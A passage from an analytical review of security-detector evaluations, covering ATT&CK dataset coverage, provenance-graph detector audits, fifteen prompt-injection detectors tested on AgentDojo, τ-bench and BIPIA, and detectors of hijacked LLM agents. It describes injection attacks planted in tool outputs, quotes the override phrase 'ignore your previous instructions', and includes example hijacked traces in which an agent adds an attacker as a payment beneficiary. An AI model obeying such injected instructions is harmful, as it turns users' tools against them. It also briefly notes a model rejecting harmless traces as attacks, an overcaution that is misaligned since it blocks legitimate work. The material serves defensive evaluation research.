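| Scanning only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All three techniques | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The formula comes closer to measuring representativeness, since a dataset scores higher when most of its techniques are common. The pseudocode measures a weighted form of coverage. Tory and Hasan sometimes describe a low score as the share of relevant techniques that a dataset covers, which the formula doesn't measure.

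The published scores are low under either reading. For healthcare, the 2024 dataset CIC-UNSW-NB15 scores 0.477, NSL-KDD 0.173 and the widely used CICIDS2017 0.101. For finance, no dataset scores above 0.395. However, the matching step adds a lot of uncertainty. In a check on 14 attack types, the chosen language model identified the right main technique for three, gave a partly correct answer for six and gave no correct answer for five.

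Tory, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look only at the energy industry. From malware, campaigns and groups connected with attacks on energy companies, they collected 274 techniques and kept the 94 that a network detector could observe. Two language models, Claude and Gemini, then answered five yes-or-no questions about each technique and dataset:

- Does the dataset contain a comparable attack?
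- Does it record the network protocol that the technique uses?
- Does it come from the same kind of environment, such as an office or an industrial plant?
- Does it include the measurements needed to detect the attack?
- Does it have more than a token number of examples?

Each "yes" answer adds 0.2 to the score, which the researchers then convert to full coverage (1), partial (0.5), unknown (0.25) or none (0). When the models' ratings differ, the researchers use the lower one.

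| Dataset | Source of the traffic | Mean score | Techniques fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | Simulated power grid | 0.563 | 35 of 94 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Office network | 0.547 | 26 of 94 |
| CIC-Modbus2023 | Simulated substation | 0.516 | 32 of 94 |
| SWaT | Water treatment plant | 0.378 | 11 of 94 |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed | 0.378 | 11 of 94 |

Three of the five questions concern the protocol, the environment and the measurements, so a dataset can score 0.6 for a technique without containing any examples of it. Sherlock's mean score of 0.563 therefore does not mean that it contains 56% of the techniques. Full coverage is closer to what a tester needs, and CIC-Modbus2023 overtakes CIC-IDS2017 on that measure.

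Combining datasets helps because they come from different environments. Tory and colleagues report a combined coverage of 92% for Sherlock, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-Modbus2023. They report 94% for all five datasets and say that only one technique is missing, but if one technique out of 94 were missing, coverage would be almost 99%. The missing technique is the misuse of Windows file sharing to move from one computer to another. Attackers who enter through an office network need ways to move between computers to reach industrial equipment. Pooling datasets also can't create recordings of attacks that combine steps in office and industrial networks, and neither paper scores combinations of techniques.

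The ratings are uncertain. Claude and Gemini agreed on 72.3% of techniques for CIC-IDS2017 but only 31.9% for Sherlock, the dataset with the highest score. When they disagreed, the lower rating counted, which would tend to reduce Sherlock's score, so it may still belong in first place. But both models rated the datasets from descriptions. Checking a sample of ratings against the actual traffic would have provided better evidence than a second model's ratings.

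A dataset's score depends heavily on the rule for counting a technique as covered. Both papers rate CIC-IDS2017 for the energy industry, but Tory and Hasan give it 0.129, the second lowest of their ten datasets, while Tory and colleagues give it 0.547, the second highest of five. A coverage figure based on ATT&CK is therefore hard to interpret without the list of techniques and the counting rule.

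### A trial with two training sets

Tory and Hasan also tested whether their scores predict how well a detector works. They trained the same kind of classifier on NSL-KDD and on CIC-UNSW-NB15, which scores higher for finance (0.395 against 0.143). Both classifiers used the same measurements of network flows and the same threshold. They then ran six kinds of scan on their own test network, between periods of normal traffic, using Nmap, a tool that finds machines and open services.

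| Training data | Flows flagged (of 232,905) | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 49,993 (21.5%) | 44.3% | 100% | 0% |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 158,526 (68.1%) | 100% | 71.2% | 38.0% |

The share of flows flagged includes false alarms, so it can't be read as recall. About 48% of the flows belonged to scans. The detector trained on CIC-UNSW-NB15 flagged every scan and more than a third of the normal traffic, while the detector trained on NSL-KDD missed over half of the scans but raised no false alarms.

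Tory and Hasan prefer the newer dataset because it gives a higher F1 score, which combines recall and precision (0.832 against 0.614). That preference depends on the unusually high share of attacks. If only 1% of flows were attacks, a detector with full recall and a 38% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 2.6%, too low for most organisations to use. The other detector might then be the better choice, despite its much lower recall. Testing several thresholds would have shown whether either training set is better at the same false-positive rate.

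The trial is also weak evidence for the dataset scores. It compares only two datasets, which differ in age, attack types and much else. Because it tests only scanning, a dataset's coverage of phishing or data theft could not have affected the result. The NSL-KDD version flagged between 8,330 and 8,335 flows in each of the six runs, although the scans were quite different, so it may have been reacting to one group of flows that appeared in every run.

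### Detectors that read system logs

Some newer detectors analyze a computer's internal logs instead of its network traffic. The logs record which programs opened which files and network connections. The detector turns them into a graph in which each node is a program, file or connection and each link is an event, then scores how suspicious each node is. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits nine such detectors, mainly on data that DARPA released from exercises in 2018 and 2019.

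The way a tester counts detections can greatly change a detector's reported precision. A detector called ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on one computer, CADETS, and has a reported precision of 93.8%. Only seven of the 994 flagged nodes were labelled as part of an attack, which is a precision of 0.7%. The higher figure comes from a rule that counts labelled nodes within two links of an alarm as detected, which turned the 994 alarms into 12,847 detections. The rule also ignores false alarms within two links of a labelled node.

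| ThreaTrace's precision on the same 994 alarms | Flagged node must be labelled | Credit for nearby nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's labels (12,852 attack nodes) | 0.7% | 93.8% |
| Labels from another detector, Orthrus (46 attack nodes) | 0.9% | 3.7% |

An alarm near an attack may still help an analyst find it. But 93.8% is not the chance that a given alarm points to a labelled node, which is how most readers would understand precision.

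The released code for Orthrus and another detector, Velox, also uses the test labels to choose among the versions of a model saved during training, picking the one that does best on the test data. When Moon and colleagues used the last saved version instead, average scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the order of the two detectors on each computer did not change.

That order did depend on the computer, so a test on only one could have put either detector ahead. With 40 trained models of each detector, Orthrus averaged 0.28 and Velox 0.18 on CADETS. On another computer, THEIA, Orthrus averaged 0.27 and Velox 0.42.

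Velox had also attracted attention because it seemed to do well using only fixed properties of each node, without information about the graph's structure. Moon and colleagues found that a programming error was giving the detector some of that information. When a node appeared as both the source and the target of events, the code multiplied its properties by 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of events in which it was the target.

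In five controlled pairs of training runs on each computer that used only the node's type, fixing the error cut the average score from 0.220 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA. The number of events is a real feature of a computer's activity, unlike the packet counters in the DARPA simulation, and a detector could reasonably use it. The mistake was to credit the result to node types alone. With richer node descriptions, the effect of the error varied, and on THEIA it was unclear.

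The choice of score can matter even when the data and labels are fixed. Moon and colleagues mostly use attack detection precision (ADP). To compute it, they rank nodes from most to least suspicious, record the share of attack campaigns the detector has reached at each level of precision, and average that share over all levels. They also count how many nodes an analyst would have to check to reach every campaign.

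Suppose there are two campaigns. One detector ranks a node from the first campaign at the top of its list but finds nothing from the second until rank 5,000. Its ADP is about 0.5 because it reaches half of the campaigns with perfect precision. Another detector first finds one campaign at rank 10 and the other at rank 20. Its ADP is only about 0.1, but an analyst who checks its top 20 nodes will find both campaigns. One trained Orthrus model came close to the first case, with an ADP of 0.501 and its last campaign found at rank 6,754.

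On a third computer, CLEARSCOPE, the two measures rank detectors differently. A detector called Kairos has a higher average ADP than Orthrus (0.154 against 0.120), but all ten trained Orthrus models reached every campaign within the first 100 nodes, compared with four of the five Kairos models. Both differences are uncertain. The ADP ranges overlap, and Moon and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results. Only one of the 15 models missed a campaign, and if all 15 had been equally likely to miss one, it would have been a Kairos model a third of the time.

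## Fifteen prompt-injection detectors tested on three benchmarks

An AI agent that reads e-mail, calendars and web pages sees text from strangers, which may contain an indirect prompt injection. A common defence is a small detector that scores every tool output (the text a tool returns, such as a list of calendar events) before the agent reads it. If the detector flags an output, the software drops that output or stops the task, so a false alarm can keep the agent from finishing ordinary work.

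*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks, AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. Researchers constructed all three, so differences between wild and synthetic attacks don't affect the results. Detection rates still varied at least as much across these benchmarks as between the two parts of MalSkillBench, on which VirusTotal's recall differed by 81 percentage points. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo, a difference of 93 points.

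### What the benchmarks contain

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. Tool outputs are in YAML, a text format that lists field names and values.

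*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its tools return records in another format, JSON. The benchmark tests whether agents follow company rules and contains no attacks, so Liu added some.

Those attacks come from a fourth benchmark, *InjecAgent*. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft its 62 malicious instructions, such as one to unlock the user's front door, and corrected them by hand. Each has a plain version and a reinforced version, which begins with a command to ignore all previous instructions. Liu appended these attacks to product names in τ-bench's shop, because a seller on a real marketplace could write such a name.

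BIPIA puts its attacks in documents, not in an agent's tool outputs. Liu used its e-mails, tables and coding questions, with an attack at the start, middle or end of each. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, describes the inserted sentences as plain commands. BIPIA sets aside half of its attacks for training detectors and half for testing them.

### Labelling outputs by replay

Scoring a detector on tool outputs requires knowing which outputs contain an attack. AgentDojo and τ-bench supply the tool calls that solve each task, so Liu could run the tools without a language model. Liu first made the calls in the original environment, which contained no attacks, and saved the outputs, all of them benign. Liu then put an attack at every injection point, repeated the calls and compared the new outputs with the saved ones. Liu labeled the outputs that had changed as injected and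 the rest as benign.

Liu first tried labelling outputs by searching each one for the attack's text. But AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it writes YAML, so the search missed every output that carried one of the main attacks and labelled them all benign. With those labels, a detector that caught the attack would have lost points for a false alarm.

Replay gives a cleaner set of outputs than a detector would see in use, because real agents make mistakes and unnecessary calls that the recorded solutions don't contain.

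### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

Agents read far more benign outputs than injected ones, so Liu compared the detectors at a low false-positive rate. For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the benign inputs, then measured recall. Choosing the threshold on the test data favours the detectors, because a company would have to choose it in advance. The false-positive rates in the last two columns are for clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold.

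| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | False-positive rate, AgentDojo | False-positive rate, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
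| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TestSavant | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
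| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. Counting the pairs from these figures reproduces the values of Kendall's tau that Liu reports:

| Benchmarks compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and BIPIA | 53 | 52 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
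| BIPIA and τ-bench | 69 | 36 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The p-value is the probability of a tau at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two rankings were unrelated. With fifteen detectors, tau has to reach about 0.39 before that probability falls below 5%. Values of 0.28 and 0.31 therefore don't show that rankings on one benchmark predict rankings on another, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship.

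The fifteen detectors are also less varied than their number suggests, since three come from ProtectAI and three from Meta's Prompt Guard series. Some of the reversals in ranking mean little. For instance, ProtectAI v1 and v2 caught 0.7% and 0.5% of AgentDojo's injections, so their order there could easily be chance.

The large changes for individual detectors are much better established. Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. Someone who chose between these two using only one agent benchmark would pick the detector that does worse on the other benchmark. Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both.

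Similar disagreements appeared in 2024. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the detector now known as PIGuard and compared it with a commercial one, LakeraGuard. LakeraGuard caught 96.4% of the injections in PINT, a benchmark from LakeraGuard's developer, and 12.0% of those in BIPIA. PIGuard caught 86.4% in PINT and 68.3% in BIPIA. The paper's average gives the two benchmarks equal weight, which puts PIGuard well ahead. LakeraGuard would lead if BIPIA's weight were below about 15%.

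### How harmless outputs affect recall

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs in the same test. It scored the harmless message "Password updated." at 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such messages through also lets through nearly every attack, so PIGuard's recall of 2.1% is partly due to the high scores it gives harmless text.

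The same may be true of Prismor, which by default flags 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. Liu suggests instead that Prismor recognises explicit commands such as "ignore your previous instructions", which InjecAgent's attacks don't resemble. This explanation is hard to accept for the reinforced attacks, because Zhan and colleagues begin them with almost exactly that command. Separate results for the plain and reinforced versions would help to show which explanation is right.

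On AgentDojo, very few benign outputs determine the threshold. Liu replayed the same 339 calls with three attack templates, and the 585 benign outputs in the test appear to be 195 outputs repeated three times. A detector that flagged two of the 195 would be flagging more than 1% of them. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges, giving them the user's request along with the tool output. The effect is clearest for the judge based on Llama 3.1, which caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2% because a few benign outputs had high scores. If the copies are identical, treating them as separate samples would also make the intervals too narrow.

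*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found the same weakness in other detectors. Several did well on measures that average over all thresholds but were much less useful when the researchers allowed only a few false alarms.

Changing the wording of the attacks affected the detectors' ranking much less than changing the benchmark. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other templates in the same environments. PIGuard's recall rose to 7.9%, Prismor's to 79.4% and Sheltron's to 26.4%. Across all fifteen detectors, 97 of the 105 pairs of detectors kept their order (tau = 0.85). The templates came from one project, shared the same attackers' goals and included variants of one another, so this doesn't show that wording never matters. But since the ranking barely changed, the large reversals between benchmarks are probably due in large part to other differences, such as the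 harmless text and the format.

### False-positive rates

The ranking by false-positive rate was much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a tau of 0.67 (p = 0.001). Of the 105 pairs of detectors, 83 kept their order, 15 reversed and 7 were tied on at least one benchmark. Liu calls false-positive behaviour on tool outputs a stable property of a detector.

The detectors' order by false-positive rate was more consistent across the two benchmarks than the rates themselves. Prismor's rate was seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo, and Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. The contrast with recall is uncertain, because fifteen detectors are too few to measure the difference between taus of 0.67 and 0.28 precisely. However, several detectors had rates below 1% on both benchmarks, which is useful evidence for anyone who needs to avoid false alarms.

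A test on ordinary prose can miss a detector's false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Liu concludes that false alarms on ordinary text do not predict those on tool outputs. The published rates instead suggest a weak relationship, with a tau of about 0.34 between false-alarm rates on ordinary text and on AgentDojo.

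One false alarm can be enough to stop a task, so false alarms affect a larger share of tasks than of outputs. AgentDojo's solutions produce an average of 3.5 outputs per task. PIGuard flags 29.5% of the clean outputs, and these false alarms would stop 59.8% of the tasks.

Li and Liu had designed PIGuard to reduce false alarms. They noticed that detectors often react to words such as "ignore", which are common in attacks but also appear in harmless sentences. They therefore trained PIGuard on extra harmless text containing words that an earlier version had wrongly flagged. PIGuard passed 87.3% of a test set of harmless sentences with such words. The test set did not include short confirmations or database records, many of which contain no suspicious words.

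Some of the false alarms depend on how the input is formatted or labelled. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and labelling the text as a tool result instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Neither change solved detection at low false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections, and the tool-result label lowered Sheltron's recall from 30.3% to 20.1%.

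### What PIGuard had seen in training

PIGuard's reputation rests partly on its results on BIPIA. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested it on BIPIA's e-mails and tables and judged it effective against indirect injections. Washington University in St. Louis publicised the result in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*. Mozilla.ai described the task as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the detectors' training data, but Li and Liu had listed BIPIA's training set, with 558 benign and 558 malicious inputs, among the sources of PIGuard's training data.

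Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean document:

| Part of BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| Text and code attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Clean e-mails | 31% |
| Clean coding questions | 22% |
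| Clean tables | 0.3% |

These are minimum figures, since the search would miss a paraphrase. The recall of 95.1% comes only from attacks in the test half, so PIGuard can't have reached it by memorising those attacks word for word. Including the training half raises recall only to 97.9%. Liu attributes the small difference to the similarity of the two halves, which BIPIA's makers generated in the same way and inserted into the same kinds of document. A high score on new attacks of this kind does not show that PIGuard would recognise injections elsewhere. *When Benchmarks Lie* addresses this by testing on a whole dataset that was left out of training.

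PIGuard may also have benefited from the clean documents. Liu excluded the training half of the attacks but describes no such exclusion for e-mails that PIGuard had already seen with a benign label. Familiar harmless text would make it easier to keep false alarms at 1%. The effect would be small for tables, which hardly appear in the training data.

Another weakness of the Mozilla.ai comparison was that its harmless inputs were all chatbot prompts, while its attacks were all inside e-mails or tables, so a detector could score well by flagging anything that looked like an e-mail. Judging by its recall of 0.96 and precision of 0.79 on the e-mail test, PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. On BIPIA's own clean documents, Liu measured a false-positive rate of only 0.2%.

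### Attacks it had seen, in a form it had not

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts without the surrounding tool response. τ-bench includes all 62 inside product records, so Liu could compare PIGuard's recall on the 53 attacks and the other nine in the same form. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

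This is good evidence that seeing an attack's words in training doesn't help a detector much. It can't rule out a small benefit, because only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, and the percentages imply that those nine appear in roughly 95 outputs. The 111 InjecAgent prompts were a tiny part of the 15,666 injections in the training data that Li and Liu describe, so PIGuard may have learned little from them. Testing PIGuard on the original short prompts would show whether it had learned to recognise them at all.

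Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than overlap in attack text. For example, Horizon-Labs was trained partly on five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from the three benchmarks in those datasets, yet Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. Prismor, by contrast, was trained on isolated prompts. The model card for its *prompt-guard-1.5b* reports a training set of about 10,000 labelled examples.

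But training on agent inputs doesn't fully explain the detectors' results. Sheltron was designed for use alongside agents and trained partly on agent inputs, yet it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's injections. PIGuard caught over half of τ-bench's injections despite no known training on similar records. The detectors also differ in size, age and design. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same attacks, presented to one as isolated prompts and to the other inside tool outputs.

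The Mozilla.ai results contain a simpler comparison that Liu doesn't use. BIPIA puts the same text attacks into e-mails and tables, and the comparison used the same harmless prompts for both:

| Detector | Recall on e-mails | Recall on tables |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% |

Sentinel missed nearly all the attacks once they were in tables. The harmless prompts were the same, so false alarms cannot explain this drop. Length may contribute, since some detectors process only the beginning of an input and would miss an attack at the end of a long table. PIGuard, whose training data included both e-mails and tables, did equally well on both.

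*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides related evidence from language models trained to resist injections. Moving a harmless task to the end of a prompt could raise the share of rejections from below 10% to as much as 90%, so the models were reacting to the task's position.

Coverage therefore depends on the form in which an attack arrives, as well as on the attacker's goal and the wording of the attack. If each of 100 attacks can arrive in an e-mail, a table, a YAML record or a JSON record, there are 400 combinations, and testing all 100 only in e-mails covers a quarter of them. BIPIA records the application and position of each attack. The taxonomy in *SoK* includes neither, so a benchmark could cover every cell of the taxonomy while testing only one form.

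### Recall by attack goal

BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups by goal. Task-irrelevant injections are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. Task-relevant injections change how the model answers the user's question, for example by making it reverse the text. Targeted injections serve a specific aim of the attacker, such as promoting a scam. The other two groups are passive and active code attacks.

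Task-irrelevant injections were the hardest to detect. At a 1% false-positive rate on BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of them and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%. No other detector or judge caught more than 20%. An overall score can hide large differences between attack types. For example, Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant injections and 88% of targeted ones but 16% of active code attacks.

The judge based on Qwen2.5 showed a very different pattern, flagging 69% of passive code attacks, 61% of active ones and 1% of task-relevant injections. Liu's instructions told the judges to look for attempts to make the assistant perform actions or tasks that the user hadn't requested. The judge may not have counted reversing the text of an answer as a separate action. Liu tried only one set of instructions, so part of the gap may come from the instructions and not from the model.

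AgentDojo and InjecAgent contain only attacks that try to make an agent take some action, such as sending money or data. Horizon-Labs' recall of 82.2% and 100.0% on them therefore doesn't measure how well it detects task-irrelevant injections in tool outputs. The BIPIA results don't measure this either, because they come from e-mails, tables and coding questions. A company might reasonably care less about an unrelated harmless task than about a bank transfer, but it should then exclude attacks that inject harmless tasks from the score it uses to choose a detector.

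### Simulated tools and fixed attacks

AgentDojo and τ-bench produce short, regular records from invented data. Real tools return long documents and untidy web pages, which could raise or lower both recall and false-positive rates. Liu expects the exact figures to change but thinks the same detectors will raise many false alarms on tool outputs and the ones built for agents will still lead. The second prediction has weaker support, because Sheltron was built for agents but did badly on AgentDojo.

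Placing the injections in product names also affects the τ-bench results. A product name is normally a few words long, so a full sentence of instructions stands out more there than in a customer review. Liu notes that attacks in reviews or sellers' messages might have favoured different detectors. Testing several locations in the same shop would show how much Sheltron's 95.2% and Horizon-Labs' 100% depend on where the injection is placed.

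None of the attacks adapt to the detector. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any fixed set. Liu used only templates that were already public, and calls the recall figures upper bounds because an attacker who knew the detector could search for wording it misses. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, so a company can measure them on its own agent's ordinary outputs.

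## Detectors of hijacked agents: from generated traces to recorded runs

The prompt-injection detectors in Liu's study read a tool output before the agent does. Another kind of detector reads the agent's trace after it has finished. The trace records which tools the agent called, what it passed to them and what they returned. If an injection has hijacked the agent, the trace should contain actions that serve the attacker, such as a payment to a stranger. These detectors don't prevent hijackings, but an alert sends the session to an analyst.

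*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests such detectors on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. A language model wrote the AgentDrift traces, while the AgentDojo traces are recordings of agents working in simulated offices and banks. Some detectors were almost perfect on AgentDrift and no better than chance on AgentDojo.

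### How the two sets of traces were made

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 traces with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model wrote each session in a single response, including the agent's reasoning, the tool outputs and a label for each step. No agent or tools were actually run. The sessions cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, programming and medicine, each with its own tools, 103 in total.

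| Category | Traces | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent completes an ordinary task |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | The session is harmless but contains suspicious-looking text |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads an injection and refuses to follow it |
| Hijacked | 5,536 | The agent takes at least one step for the attacker |

In one hijacked trace, a user asks about a loan. The fee-lookup tool returns a fake policy requiring the customer's data to be sent to an outside address, and the agent adds that address as a payment beneficiary.

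A manual check of 1,200 traces found that 99.6% had correct labels at every step. An earlier check by the model that had generated the traces was useless for the hard negatives because it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500, often on the grounds that harmless requests should be labelled as attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDojo runs by five language models. The models chose their own actions and the tools really ran, but the attacks were not from the wild. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote the attackers' goals and filled the accounts with invented data. A run counts as hijacked if the benchmark's security check finds that the attacker's goal was reached. After dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls, Abbasi and colleagues had 2,294 hijacked runs, 392 benign ones and 4,987 in which the attack failed. GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked runs.

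### The detectors and AUROC

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors:

- The behaviour detector uses ten features that don't name any tools, such as the number of calls.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- The text detector uses the frequencies of words in the whole trace, including the injected text.
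- The step detector converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning. It is a reimplementation of a design that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, had trained and tested on AgentDrift.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked trace a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUROC doesn't require a threshold or depend on the share of attacks in the test set, so an analyst can't use it to predict how many alerts will be false.

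### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector reads N sessions and a share π of them are hijacked. If its recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, it correctly flags rπN sessions and wrongly flags f(1 − π)N. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On AgentDrift, the combined detector has an AUROC of 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked training traces. On the test traces, its recall was 77.1% and its false-positive rate 19.2%. The test set has 831 hijacked and 825 harmless traces, so the detector's precision there is about 80%. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would flag about 15 of those and 188 of the other 980, and its precision would be 7.6%.

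The sequence detector's AUROC is only slightly higher, at 0.936, but its false-positive rate of 4.5% gives it a precision of 23.8% at 2% prevalence. To reach even 50% precision with its present recall, the combined detector would have to lower its false-positive rate to about 1.6%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries would have a precision of 66%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, its precision would be 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be.

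The formula also works well on measured data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector from outside security whose precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets where at least 82% of the items were positive. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were positive, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%.

Nobody knows what share of real agent sessions attackers hijack. Abbasi and colleagues chose a range of 1% to 10%, partly because their test set was too small for lower rates. For a share of 0.1%, the formula gives the combined detector a precision of 0.4%.

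### Benign inputs need coverage too

A false-positive rate is a weighted average over kinds of benign input, just as recall is a weighted average over kinds of attack. The combined detector flags 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary benign traces and 38.7% of its hard negatives. Changing the mix of the two changes its precision, even though the detector, the attacks and the 2% prevalence stay the same:

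| Harmless traces in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test set | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The first and last rows are extremes. If hard negatives made up 5% of harmless sessions, precision would be about 10.7%.

Over the range Abbasi and colleagues studied, precision depends more on prevalence than on this mix, although they write that it depends equally on both. Raising prevalence from 1% to 10% increases the combined detector's precision from about 4% to 31%, nearly eightfold, while varying the mix changes it threefold. The mix is still important, since testing only on hard negatives lowers precision as much as halving the prevalence.

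Many of AgentDrift's hard negatives also resemble one another. About three quarters mention $5,000, and about three quarters mention an audit address at the user's own company. Few involve a legitimate request to send something outside the company, though Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add more of these. The 38.7% figure therefore describes a narrow group of suspicious-looking sessions.

Testers also have to decide how to classify failed attacks. The combined detector flags 21.8% of them, but Abbasi and colleagues left them out of the precision figures. In the AgentDojo runs, failed attacks are about twice as common as hijackings. At that ratio, 1,000 sessions with 20 hijackings would include about 43 failed attacks, and the detector would flag about nine of them. Those alerts would be useful to an analyst who wants to know about attempts, but perhaps not to one who has to repair damage.

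The source of benign inputs can matter as much as their content. In *PIDS-Bench*, a prompt-injection detector with an F1 score above 0.98 wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. Training detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts made for the benchmark, but left many on the public ones. No threshold gave any of the three detectors trained for the study both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. These prompts were meant to provoke false alarms, so the results don't predict false-positive rates on ordinary traffic.

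### When the agent uses unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test whose tool also appears in the benign training traces:

tool coverage = calls to tools seen in training / all calls in the test

If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and 400 go to a calendar program that was absent from training, tool coverage is 60%. Tool coverage measures how well the training data prepare a detector for the test, whereas attack-space coverage describes which attacks the test contains.

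To vary tool coverage without changing anything else, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in AgentDrift's test traces:

| Tool coverage | AUROC, behaviour detector | AUROC, combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 77.5% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48.3% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 22.5% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

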